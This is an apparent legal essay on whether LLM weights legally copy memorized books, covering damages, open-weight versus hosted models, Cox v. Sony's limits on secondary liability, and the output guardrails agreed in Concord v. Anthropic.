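The first *Harry Potter* novel is an easy case under Lemley and Cooper's test. Llama 3.1 70B generates nearly all of it from a prompt of a few characters, with the same result each time. They also obtained hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence. They compare this to a stored computer program and think a court would probably find that a copy exists.

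Meta trained a model on the novel *Sandman Slim*, but thousands of attempts to extract the text recovered no significant part of it. Lemley and Cooper therefore see no copy in the weights in any meaningful legal sense, though they add that better extraction methods may change the answer for some works.

The difficult case is a work that the model reproduces only about once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a tree that branches at every token. Nobody would say that the 999 other outputs were already stored in the model, since its possible outputs outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, too many to store in a file that fits on one computer. If those outputs exist only once the model generates them, the same seems true of the one that matches the book. On this view, the model holds ingredients, and the copy first exists when someone extracts it.

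They also give a counterargument. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the other outputs has a probability of one in a hundred million. The passage is then far more likely than its neighbors on the tree, which makes it less obvious that the model doesn't contain it. They still tentatively conclude that the model probably contains no copy if extraction takes thousands of attempts.

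The number of attempts depends on the decoding rule as well as the weights, which undermines this conclusion. A 50-token passage with an extraction probability of 0.001 can include at most nine tokens with a probability of one half or less, because ten would bring the product below 0.001. The other 41 or more each have a probability above one half, so they must be the model's first choices. If the less likely tokens are first choices too, greedy decoding produces the whole passage on every attempt. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that deterministic methods often recover such passages, so many works that seem to need a thousand tries may belong in the same category as *Harry Potter*.

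Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the decoding rule, while users of a hosted model are limited to what the company allows. A court that considers how easily people can extract a work in practice may therefore find a copy in published weights but not in the same weights when a company hosts them.

### The Copyright Office's view

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, considered whether model weights are copies of training data in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025. Google had told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI had described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. Developers admitted to some memorization but called it a rare bug, and Meta cited a study that found a rate of about 1 percent. The Office answered that even 1 percent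 may not be trivial, since the training set in that study had more than 200 million documents. It also noted that distributing a model would distribute any data the model had memorized.

According to Cline Williams, the Copyright Office's criterion is whether the model has memorized substantial protectable expression from the work in question. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* explains that the Office compares weights to other files that encode or compress content. Such a file can be a copy even if people can't perceive the content directly, as long as a machine can reproduce it.

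Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case to support its view. That view does not bind the courts, and the Office published the report only as a "pre-publication version". But the comparison with compressed files follows the statutory definition fairly closely, and it gives plaintiffs an official statement to quote.

Cooper and Grimmelmann had already argued that a model is a copy, in the legal sense, of whatever it has memorized. They require the probability of a near-exact match to be high enough to rule out coincidence. Cooper later took a narrower view with Lemley. They accept that ruling out coincidence proves memorization, but they don't think it proves that a copy persists in the model. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* would count as copied in Llama 3.1 70B under the first view but not the second, because most of what the model memorized of the book is practically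 impossible to extract.

Lemley and Cooper's narrower view fits the statute better for the passages a model is least likely to produce. A copy must embody a work stably enough for someone to reproduce it, and a passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to obtain hardly meets that description. For passages that a determined person could obtain in an afternoon, the Copyright Office's reading seems at least as good, because the definition of a copy does not require reproduction to be easy.

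### Whether extraction proves copying

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that extracting a work from a model doesn't prove that the model contains a copy of it. They agree that weights encode information about the training data, but argue that courts have usually cared whether people can retrieve a work by ordinary means. Anyone can open an ordinary PDF with standard software, but if the PDF is encrypted and nobody has the key, they say it arguably isn't a copy, even though it contains the same information.

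Haviv and colleagues argue that an extraction attack is a poor substitute for a PDF reader because it is unreliable and often uses prior knowledge of the work. Cooper's team, for example, extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with other passages from the book. Haviv's team compares this to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with special tools, and to reconstructing pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what a person saw, but the software fills in a great deal, and nobody would say the person's brain contains a copy of the picture.

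Lemley and Cooper reply that this confuses how people detect memorization with what causes it. The prompt affects whether the passage becomes visible, but training has already put the passage in the weights, and properly designed tests rule out the prompt as its source. They also reject the comparison with brain scans, because a separate program draws the picture from a scan, while the model itself generates the extracted text.

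Their reply is convincing for heavily memorized books. Haviv and colleagues want a test that works like a PDF reader, without prior information about the file, and the *Harry Potter* experiment comes close because the model supplied nearly all of the text. The objection is stronger against the fifty-token tests, which only someone who already has the book can run. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models plainly contain copies, such as the nearest-neighbor algorithm, a simple method that keeps its training examples and compares new cases with them.

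They also argue that the user is responsible for extraction. American courts generally require a deliberate act, called volitional conduct, before they hold someone directly liable for copying. In a case about a cable company's remote video recorder, the court held that subscribers made the recordings, because they chose the programs and pressed the button. Haviv and colleagues consider choosing a prompt a similar act.

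That may determine who made an output, but not whether the weights were already a copy. A developer who uploads weights has deliberately distributed that file, whatever users do with it later. The developer's better argument, which Lemley and Cooper mention, is that nobody decided to put the novel in the weights. A court might accept this for copying during training, but it seems harder to accept from a developer who tested the model, found the novel and then published the file.

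Haviv and colleagues would judge infringement by a model's outputs instead. Memorization tests can overstate infringement by counting generic or functional material, and can miss infringing outputs that contain nothing memorized. Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic to this as policy, and would delete "reproduced" from the definition of a copy if they could, so that an object would count as a copy only if people could perceive the work from it or the work could otherwise be communicated to them. But they don't think current law permits an output-based test, because courts have held that unused copies can infringe and have repeatedly rejected the idea that copyright covers only works that communicate something to an audience.

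### One award per work

Lemley and Cooper infer that, if weights are copies, publishing them may lead to higher damages than hosting them, because each download copies the memorized works again. They think this makes little sense as policy but seems to follow from a strict application of the law.

The rules on damages make the difference smaller than that suggests. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, an owner who claims statutory damages, the kind Anthropic faced in *Bartz*, gets one award "for all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". The award for a novel therefore falls within the same range whether one person or a million people downloaded the model containing it.

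| Amount per work | 50 registered works | 10,000 registered works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $37,500 | $7.5 million |
| $30,000 (maximum if not willful) | $1.5 million | $300 million |
| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $7.5 million | $1.5 billion |

A work generally qualifies for statutory damages only if it was registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Fifty works at the highest rate cost as much as 10,000 at the lowest. The largest figure in the table happens to equal Anthropic's settlement, which covered far more works at a much lower rate.

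The number of memorized works and the developer's state of mind thus affect the award far more than the number of downloads. A hosting company whose weights contain the same novels has also copied them and faces the same range of damages. Publishing the weights could still raise the award within that range, because a judge or jury may treat worldwide distribution as more serious than copying inside one company. It could also help prove willfulness if the developer knew about the memorized novels before release. Testing a model and ignoring the results is therefore risky, but so is refusing to test, because courts also treat reckless disregard as willful.

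Plaintiffs have tried to multiply awards by the number of people who distributed infringing copies. In *Friedman v. Live Nation* (2016), a photographer sought a separate award for each retailer that had sold merchandise with his pictures. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, refused because he had not sued the retailers and proved their liability. In 2011, a New York judge also refused to multiply damages against the file-sharing company LimeWire by the number of users who had shared each song. An author could make the same argument about each download of a model, but these decisions weigh against it.

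The limit applies to infringements in the same lawsuit. A developer who loses and then publishes another model containing the same novel can expect another suit and another award, and would find it very hard to deny that the second infringement was willful.

### What each download still adds

A copyright owner can instead claim actual damages and any profits the infringer made from the infringement. These have no fixed limit per work, and each download could in principle add to them. An owner who registered too late for statutory damages can claim only these.

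Lost sales and recoverable profits may be modest in practice. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) puts Llama downloads at more than a billion. If every download contained a certain novel and one in 100,000 replaced a $10 purchase, the author would have lost about $100,000 in sales, less than the highest statutory award for one work. Both assumptions are probably generous to the author. Profits would also be difficult to claim because Meta gives the weights away, so an author would have to connect the company's income from other products to one book among a vast amount of training data.

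The effect on downloaders is clearer. If the weights contain a copy of a protected work, a company that saves them to its server makes another copy and is directly liable unless it has a defense. Cline Williams describes a ruling in *Andersen* that let artists continue a claim against a company that had downloaded and used an already trained model. The court did not finally decide whether the model contained their works. The same theory could apply to companies that build new models from published weights. The U.S. Copyright Office cites Perplexity's Sonar and Nvidia's Nemotron, both based on Llama 3, as examples of such models.

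Such a company could be liable for novels it never chose to copy and may not know are in the weights, though a court can reduce statutory damages to $200 per work if the company had no reason to suspect it was infringing. Businesses might ask developers for evidence of low memorization, or use a hosted model so that they never hold the weights. Either response would give a developer a commercial reason to care about memorization even if nobody sued it.

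Courts can also order an infringer to stop copying and order infringing copies destroyed. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for judges to refuse, since a model has many lawful uses and nobody can reliably remove a single work from existing weights. But a company might still settle to avoid the risk of such an order.

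A destruction order could take away a hosting company's only copies of a model that was expensive to train. An open-weight developer would have to delete its own copies and stop offering the file, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it unless the author sued them as well. The order would therefore hurt the hosting company more, and it would help the author less if the weights had been published. A judge who recognizes that an order can't recall the file might refuse to order destruction, or might instead set statutory damages near the top of the range.

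### Defenses and the difficulty of a class action

Memorizing only a sentence or two of a book may not be enough to infringe, because courts ignore copying that is *de minimis*, or too trivial to matter.

Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this rule to copies that people can't realistically see. Courts have sometimes excused a film that briefly shows an entire artwork in the background, because viewers would hardly notice it. A novel inside a hosted model might seem similar if safeguards effectively prevent users from seeing it. No court has accepted this argument for a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite an empirical study that found *de minimis* arguments usually fail. The argument would be even weaker for published weights, because downloaders can remove the safeguards. At most, the developer could argue that extraction is difficult even with full access to the weights.

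The copy in the weights may also be fair use. If no user ever sees the novel, its only effect is to influence how the model writes other things, and the arguments that justified training also apply to the copy. However, the Supreme Court gave more importance to commercial purpose in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), and a model is more clearly a commercial product than a training set. A developer who publishes weights also can't promise that no user will see the novel.

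The federal government has sided with developers on fair use more generally. In a filing in the OpenAI litigation, the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding fair use could hold back creative and scientific progress. The filing may influence judges, but it addresses the development of language models as a whole, so a court could accept its argument and still find that a memorized copy of a particular novel infringes.

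The difficulty of combining many authors' claims may be the practical limit on exposure. In a class action for damages, common questions must generally outweigh individual ones. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* could rely on one course of conduct, Anthropic's downloading of pirated books. Memorization differs from book to book, so a class of authors would need evidence about each work, including how much of it the model had memorized and whether those parts were protectable.

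Collecting this evidence is expensive. Lemley and Cooper report that tests on about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3 took more than a year of computing time on a graphics processor. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take a thousand processors more than a year. A large AI company could afford that, but Books3 is only a small part of what Meta used to train Llama.

Without a class action, many authors have little reason to sue. The minimum award for one novel is $750, which would not pay for an expert witness. A publisher or record company that owns thousands of works is in a much better position because it can combine its claims in one suit and first test its best-known titles, which models tend to memorize. The lower figures in the table therefore understate the risk from a large rightsholder, even if most individual authors never bring a claim.

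### Whether open models deserve special treatment

Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, argues that copyright law should treat open and closed models the same. American copyright law has no exemption for open-source software or models. If Llama contains a memorized copy of *Harry Potter*, he writes, every download was probably a distribution of the novel by Meta. Meta cannot excuse this by saying it cannot retrieve the files, since it chose to release them.

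He also criticizes developers who describe their models as research. Hardly any of Llama's downloads come from scientists, and many other open models have licenses that permit commercial use. A research exemption could let a nonprofit collect protected works and train a model on them, and any company could then download a model it could not lawfully have made itself.

Atkinson would protect only developers that meet four conditions. They must be nonprofits, have scientific research as their main purpose, use licenses that forbid commercial use and require adaptations to be shared on the same terms, and restrict access to verified researchers at nonprofit institutions. Meta would fail several of these conditions. Atkinson accepts that his approach could make open development prohibitively expensive, but says nobody has shown that the benefits of open development outweigh the harm.

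Grimmelmann takes a more favorable view of releasing weights, which he called "a kind of public service" in an interview that Atkinson quotes. He said judges might be less skeptical of companies that do it. The research on memorized books supports him because it depended on published weights. A rule that punishes publication would discourage the developers whose models are easiest to check for memorization.

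Atkinson's proposal would let some of this research continue, but restricted access is hard to maintain, as the leak of the first Llama model showed. He is more persuasive when he argues that difficulty is no excuse, at least for a developer who knew what the weights contained. But he goes too far in saying that nearly all use of copyrighted works by generative AI companies should count as infringement, since two courts had already found training to be fair use when he wrote.

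Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule for all developers that bases liability on infringing outputs and not on copies nobody sees. The rule would neither exempt open models nor burden them more than closed ones, and they see no reason to think distributing a model's weights makes it more harmful. Under that rule, publishing weights that contain a memorized novel would not by itself infringe. The developer's exposure would depend on whether the law holds it responsible for what other people generate.

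## Cox v Sony: liability for what users do with released weights

If an American court decides that a model's weights are not copies of the novels the model has memorized, the developer can publish the weights without distributing any novel. Someone who downloads them may still generate a chapter of one, and the novel's author can sue over that chapter because it is an ordinary copy. In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* sharply limited when a company is liable for infringement by its customers. The case was about internet access, but AI companies began citing it within weeks.

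### Whose act makes the copy

Direct copyright liability in the United States depends on volition, meaning the deliberate act that makes the copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the user usually performs that act, on a machine the developer doesn't control and perhaps years after the upload.

A hosting company, whose own servers generate the text, can cite the ruling that a cable company's subscribers made the recordings on its remote video recorder. But each of those subscribers chose a particular program. Someone who asks a chatbot a general question and receives a page of a novel has not chosen to copy anything, so it seems odd to say that the user made the copy. (The Munich court held the operator responsible even when users asked for a song by its title.)

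American judges have not settled whether developers are liable for what users do with released weights. In 2024, Judge William Orrick considered a suit by artists against Stability AI and three other companies. He wrote that whether the claim was for direct infringement or for inducing others to infringe "depends on how Stable Diffusion works" and how people other than Stability implement it, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

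If the user is the direct infringer, the author can sue the user. But a person who runs a model at home is hard to find and may have little money, so the author will look for a way to sue the developer.

### Secondary liability before Cox

Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. It does not require knowledge, so a nightclub owner can be liable for a band that plays unlicensed songs. Contributory liability falls on someone who helps or encourages the infringer. Under a 1971 formula, courts in New York imposed it on anyone who knew or had reason to know of an infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

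In 1984, the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because the device had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a program to watch later. In *Grokster* (2005), it held that two file-sharing companies could be liable for inducement, even though their software also had lawful uses, because they had promoted it as a tool for infringement.

In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* mainly claimed that the companies themselves infringed copyright when their models reproduced articles. It argued in the alternative that, if users were the direct infringers, the companies had materially contributed to the users' infringement. In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) allowed this alternative claim to proceed.

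The companies said nobody had shown that any user infringed. They cited a 1998 case in which the legal publisher West could name only one person who had used a rival's discs to recreate its compilation, and that person was West's own lawyer. Judge Sidney Stein answered that the *Times* had attached more than 100 pages of examples and described widely publicized cases of users obtaining protected text. That was enough at an early stage, when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

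An author suing over an open-weight model would probably find it harder to prove that users infringed, because the developer has no logs of what downloaded copies generate. If the author's own expert extracts a book, this proves memorization but doesn't show that any member of the public has infringed. Some people who extract books, such as researchers measuring memorization, may have a fair use defense, and the developer can't be secondarily liable for lawful copying.

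Stein also explained why the Betamax decision did not protect OpenAI. Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, but OpenAI has an ongoing relationship with its users because its models answer every prompt. The plaintiffs also alleged that OpenAI had built its models from their articles, and so had supplied the works as well as the means of copying them. Stein compared this to *Kalem v. Harper Brothers*, a 1911 case in which a film company was liable for selling an unlicensed film of *Ben Hur* to dealers who arranged for its exhibition.

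A developer that only publishes weights has no such ongoing relationship, since its contact with the user can end at the download. The comparison with *Ben Hur* could still apply, but it is strongest if the weights contain the article. An author who can prove that they do has a claim for direct infringement and little need for a secondary liability claim.

### The Supreme Court's decision

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended service, and a subscriber risked losing service permanently after 13 notices. Cox said this system had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement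 in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying.

A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 per work. The appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld contributory liability and ordered a new decision on damages.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

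- The provider induced the infringement, which means it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored its service to infringement, which means the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

A provider is no longer liable for contributory infringement just because it knows that some customers infringe and does too little to stop them. The law professor Ochoa (2026) concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the old test of knowledge plus material contribution. Like Stein, Thomas cited *Kalem*, but he emphasized that the film company had advertised its film for the infringing use. That makes the case an example of inducement and weakens Stein's comparison.

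Although Thomas wrote about services, he took the test from cases about a video recorder and file-sharing software, so it probably covers released weights too.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to these two forms. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, as in other areas of law. Under that approach, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, for instance when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it. Cox lacked such knowledge because the notices identified connections, not the people using them.

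Even this broader approach would probably protect most developers of open-weight models. Sotomayor relied on a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. The manufacturers knew some dealers sold to cartels, but Mexico had not plausibly shown that they knew which ones. A developer that publishes a model containing much of *Harry Potter* may be sure somebody will extract the book, but it doesn't know who. A hosting company can often see which account typed the prompt, so it would face a greater risk of liability for aiding and abetting.

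### The end of the *Times*'s claim about users

AI companies soon relied on *Cox* in court. In April, the Singapore company Nanonoble cited it against Disney (Robertson, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, 2026). Midjourney, which hosts an image generator, did the same in July, arguing that film and television companies had no evidence that it encouraged users to produce their material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026).

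Before the court ruled on its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users, The New York Times offered to drop it in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed on June 25. The newspaper also asked to replace a separate claim against Microsoft with allegations that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own infringement and supplied OpenAI with tools tailored to that infringement.

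In August, Stein dismissed the claim about users with prejudice, so the *Times* can't bring it again. He also refused to let the newspaper add the new theories against Microsoft, because it had not shown good cause for changing its complaint so late. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the publisher Ziff Davis gave up its contributory claim too. However, Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim without prejudice for models including GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, so the publisher could bring it again for those models.

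Stein never decided how *Cox* applies to a chatbot because the plaintiffs dropped these claims. But the *Times* had successfully defended its claim a year earlier, and it probably would not have dropped it if its lawyers thought it could survive. The newspaper can still argue that OpenAI itself makes the copies when its servers generate an article, which makes volition more important than before. An author suing over text from downloaded weights can't make the same argument against the developer, because the developer's servers did not generate the text.

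### Whether *Cox* favors publication

*Cox* protects developers who release weights and developers who host their models about equally from contributory liability. A general-purpose language model has many lawful uses either way, so neither developer is contributorily liable unless it encourages infringement. Releasing weights does reduce a developer's exposure to direct liability, because a company that hosts its model makes the copy on its own servers, and perhaps to vicarious liability.

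*Cox* did not change the rules on vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court had declined to hear Sony's appeal on that issue. It is easy to show that a hosting company has control, since it can block prompts, filter outputs and close accounts, but harder to show that it profits from infringement. In *Cox*, subscribers paid for internet access, and the appeals court found no direct benefit from their infringement. An AI company that charges a monthly fee can make the same argument, unless customers pay partly to get protected material. That would be easier to prove against an image generator known for drawing famous characters than against a chatbot that occasionally reproduces a news article. The *Times* did not offer to drop its vicarious claim in June.

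A developer that gives its weights away has a good defense on both control and profit, because it can't see or stop what people generate and earns nothing each time they run the model. A May 2026 ruling supports this view. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes a suit by authors against the chipmaker, which also makes software for training language models. The judge dismissed the vicarious liability claim but allowed the authors to revise it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had the legal right or practical ability to stop customers from using infringing material, or that access to the pirated books drew customers to NVIDIA.

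License terms might complicate this. If a developer reserves the right to end a user's license for copyright infringement, an author could argue that the developer has the legal right to stop the infringer. The developer would reply that it has no practical way to find out who is infringing. A permissive license such as MIT reserves no such right, so a developer that uses a more restrictive license may give an author a slightly stronger argument for holding it liable.

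*Cox* therefore favors publishing the weights when the dispute is only about outputs, but the advantage may be small. If OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs is roughly right, a hosting company's liability for regurgitated text may be modest, and publishing the weights would save it little. The studios' claims against image generators could be larger, since users often ask for a character by name.

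The advantage also depends on the weights not being copies. *Cox* covers liability for other people's infringement, so it doesn't protect a developer whose own upload distributes a memorized novel. If courts decide that weights are copies of the works they memorize, a developer that publishes a model to avoid liability for a few outputs would face a direct claim for every memorized book in the file. Developers with well-tested models that memorize little could benefit from *Cox* without much of this risk.

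### Marketing and helpful scripts

A developer can lose the protection of *Cox* through what it tells users. Stability's chief executive said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. The artists used this as evidence that Stability induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. Stability answered that one isolated word could not prove an intent to encourage infringement, especially since the artists did not dispute that the model had substantial lawful uses (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024).

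Orrick let the claim proceed in August 2024, finding it plausible that Stable Diffusion "was created to facilitate that infringement by design" (quoted in Manatt's *Artists' Amended Complaint Against Generative AI Companies Passes Key Hurdles*). That reasoning is harder to defend after *Cox*, because a model with substantial lawful uses is not tailored to infringement, even if its developer trained it on protected pictures. The chief executive's statement is still relevant to inducement, but it is weak evidence, because he was boasting about what the model could do and did not invite anyone to copy a picture. The boast was also inaccurate, given how few training images researchers have recovered.

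The case would be different if the developer advertised an image model with pictures of Darth Vader, or published a prompt that produces a particular novel and recommended trying it. An author would also have good evidence of intent if employees wrote in internal messages that they were releasing the weights so that users could escape the website's filters. Publishing without a filter is not enough on its own to show intent. In *Grokster*, the lack of filters counted against the companies because there was other evidence of intent, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has Andersen v. Stability AI order given life to active inducement claims* (2024) explains.

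The NVIDIA case shows that a developer can also face legal risk without any marketing. Authors suing NVIDIA alleged that it gave customers scripts to download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) responded in its brief on *Cox* that its software was a general-purpose platform and that nobody had alleged it promoted infringement. The court considered the scripts separately from the rest of the platform and found that they plausibly had no purpose except to make infringement faster. It also held that advertising is only one example of inducement, so supplying the code could be another.

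Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) stresses that the authors still have to prove these allegations. Even so, the ruling should worry developers who publish their training code along with their weights, because a script that fetches a pirated dataset may expose them to a claim that the weights alone would not. The same approach might apply to a small add-on file that someone trains solely to make a model reproduce one author's books.

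### Sites that host model files

Most people download weights from a website such as Hugging Face, which did not train the models it offers. American law has a safe harbor for sites that store users' files. A site that meets the safe harbor's conditions does not owe damages for infringing files that users upload. The conditions include promptly removing a file after a valid notice from the copyright owner and having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

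If weights are not copies, the site has little need of this protection, because the file does not infringe and there is nothing to take down. The site is even further removed from the infringing output than the developer, and *Cox* protects it unless it encourages infringement. Sotomayor complained that the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete for internet providers, and other companies also seem to value it less. In May 2026, Google abandoned its safe harbor defense in a suit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026).

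If weights are copies, the site stores and transmits copies of every memorized work, and the safe harbor becomes valuable again. But complying with a notice could mean removing a whole general-purpose model because of one novel. The site would have trouble judging the notice, since checking for memorization requires a copy of the book and some expertise. The uploader could dispute the notice, and other users might re-upload the same weights under a different name.

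Courts disagree about whether a site that ignores such notices can be liable. A photographer sent Twitter more than 100 notices and says it did nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a federal court in California let his claims proceed six days after the *Cox* decision, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But another court, in a case about karaoke machines sold on eBay, held that knowingly leaving listings up is not inducement. Goldman notes in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* that eBay had apparently honored the notices it received but had not kept new listings from appearing.

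The eBay ruling is easier to reconcile with *Cox*, since Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and a failure to act. Still, a site that removes files after valid notices is safer under either decision. A site that also runs models for its visitors is in a different position because, like a hosting company, it generates the outputs on its own servers.

### Companies that deploy open models

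Many users of open-weight models are businesses. A company might download a model, train it further on its own documents and offer it to customers as a chatbot. The company runs the servers and controls the service, so it faces the same claims over outputs as OpenAI does, although it did not choose the original training data. If the chatbot regurgitates a novel, the author may be able to sue the company directly. A claim against the original developer becomes even harder, because the text reached the reader through another business's service, which the developer does not control.

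The company would probably have to bear the loss itself. The law firm Reed Smith notes that licenses for open-weight models, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, typically disclaim all responsibility. The disclaimer prevents the company from passing its losses back to the developer, but it doesn't protect the developer from claims by an author who never agreed to it. By contrast, many providers of hosted models promise to cover a customer sued for copyright infringement over the model's output, usually on condition that the customer keeps the provider's filters on.

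Reed Smith also warns that training a model further can remove its safeguards, even if the company doing the training doesn't intend it to. The company usually can't see what the model was originally trained on, so it may not know which works to test for. It has no defense under *Cox* if a court decides that its own servers made the copy.

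## Concord v Anthropic: output filters

A company that hosts a model may be directly liable when its servers regurgitate a protected text, but it can put a filter between the model and the user. Filters helped Anthropic settle part of a suit that music publishers brought over lyrics generated by its hosted model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to keep its filters running, but the two sides still disagree about what the filters prove.

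### The agreement on guardrails

Concord, Universal, ABKCO and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 500 songs (later 499). They claimed Anthropic had copied the lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduced them for users. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant while the case is pending. The case began in Tennessee and moved to California in 2024, where Judge Eumi Lee took over.

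Anthropic told the court that it had always had "guardrails" against infringing outputs and that any past failure was a "bug" and not a "feature", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

At the end of 2024, the parties resolved the part of the injunction request that concerned Anthropic's guardrails. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic promised to maintain its guardrails on existing models and products and to apply similar ones to new models. It may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply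 in writing. The reply must explain how and when Anthropic will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the court to intervene.

The agreement sets no threshold for a match and no maximum error rate, so it mostly commits Anthropic to continue what it was already doing. It also expressly rules out any admission of liability, so the publishers overstated it when they later announced that Anthropic had "conceded the merits" of their claims about outputs (reported in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*).

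A developer of an open-weight model could not have made the same promise. It could run a filter on its own website and publish an improved model after a complaint, but it could not make anyone who had already downloaded the weights use the filter or the improved model.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

The publishers still wanted Lee to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics, but she refused on March 25, 2025. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* explains that the publishers had not asked Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any existing model. Even so, Lee found the request unmanageable because the publishers could not specify how many songs it covered or how Anthropic could check its compliance.

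Lee also found no proof of irreparable harm, which a preliminary injunction requires. The publishers feared for their reputation, but she noted that this harm came largely from Claude's outputs, which the parties had already dealt with. The publishers also had not shown that training reduced their license fees from lyric websites, which do not compete with Claude. Even if it had, damages could compensate them later.

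The guardrails therefore helped Anthropic, because they gave the publishers a remedy for outputs without taking the model out of service and made it harder for them to show that the rest of the dispute was urgent. The Munich court, by contrast, ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing lyrics in the models themselves, which a filter cannot do. But Lee was deciding only what should happen while the case was pending, so the publishers can ask for a broader order if Anthropic loses.

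### What guardrails prove

For a time, the guardrails also counted against Anthropic. In March 2025, Lee dismissed the publishers' secondary liability claims, partly because they had not shown that Anthropic knew of specific infringements by users. The publishers revised their complaint, and in October she let the claims proceed. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* says she ruled that the guardrails prove Anthropic knew users were generating protected lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) says, more carefully, only that the publishers had "plausibly alleged" this knowledge.

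Even so, a company might hesitate to install a filter if plaintiffs can use it as evidence of knowledge. *Cox* has largely removed this problem for contributory liability, because knowing about users' infringement is no longer enough to make a company liable. The publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in April 2026, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*.

The remaining claims concern Anthropic's own copying and the removal of copyright notices. Both sides have asked Lee to decide the main issues without a trial. The publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, and that Claude produced the original lyrics, distorted versions of them, and new lyrics that could replace the originals. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a case-tracking website's summary, adds that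 the publishers distinguish their case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the authors there had shown no infringing outputs. The publishers also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content".

Anthropic answers that training on lyrics was transformative and that it collected the lyrics incidentally with other web text. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it also argues that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, and that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer. To rebut the publishers' claim that generated lyrics dilute their market, it cites Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that there was "no indication" of a material problem.

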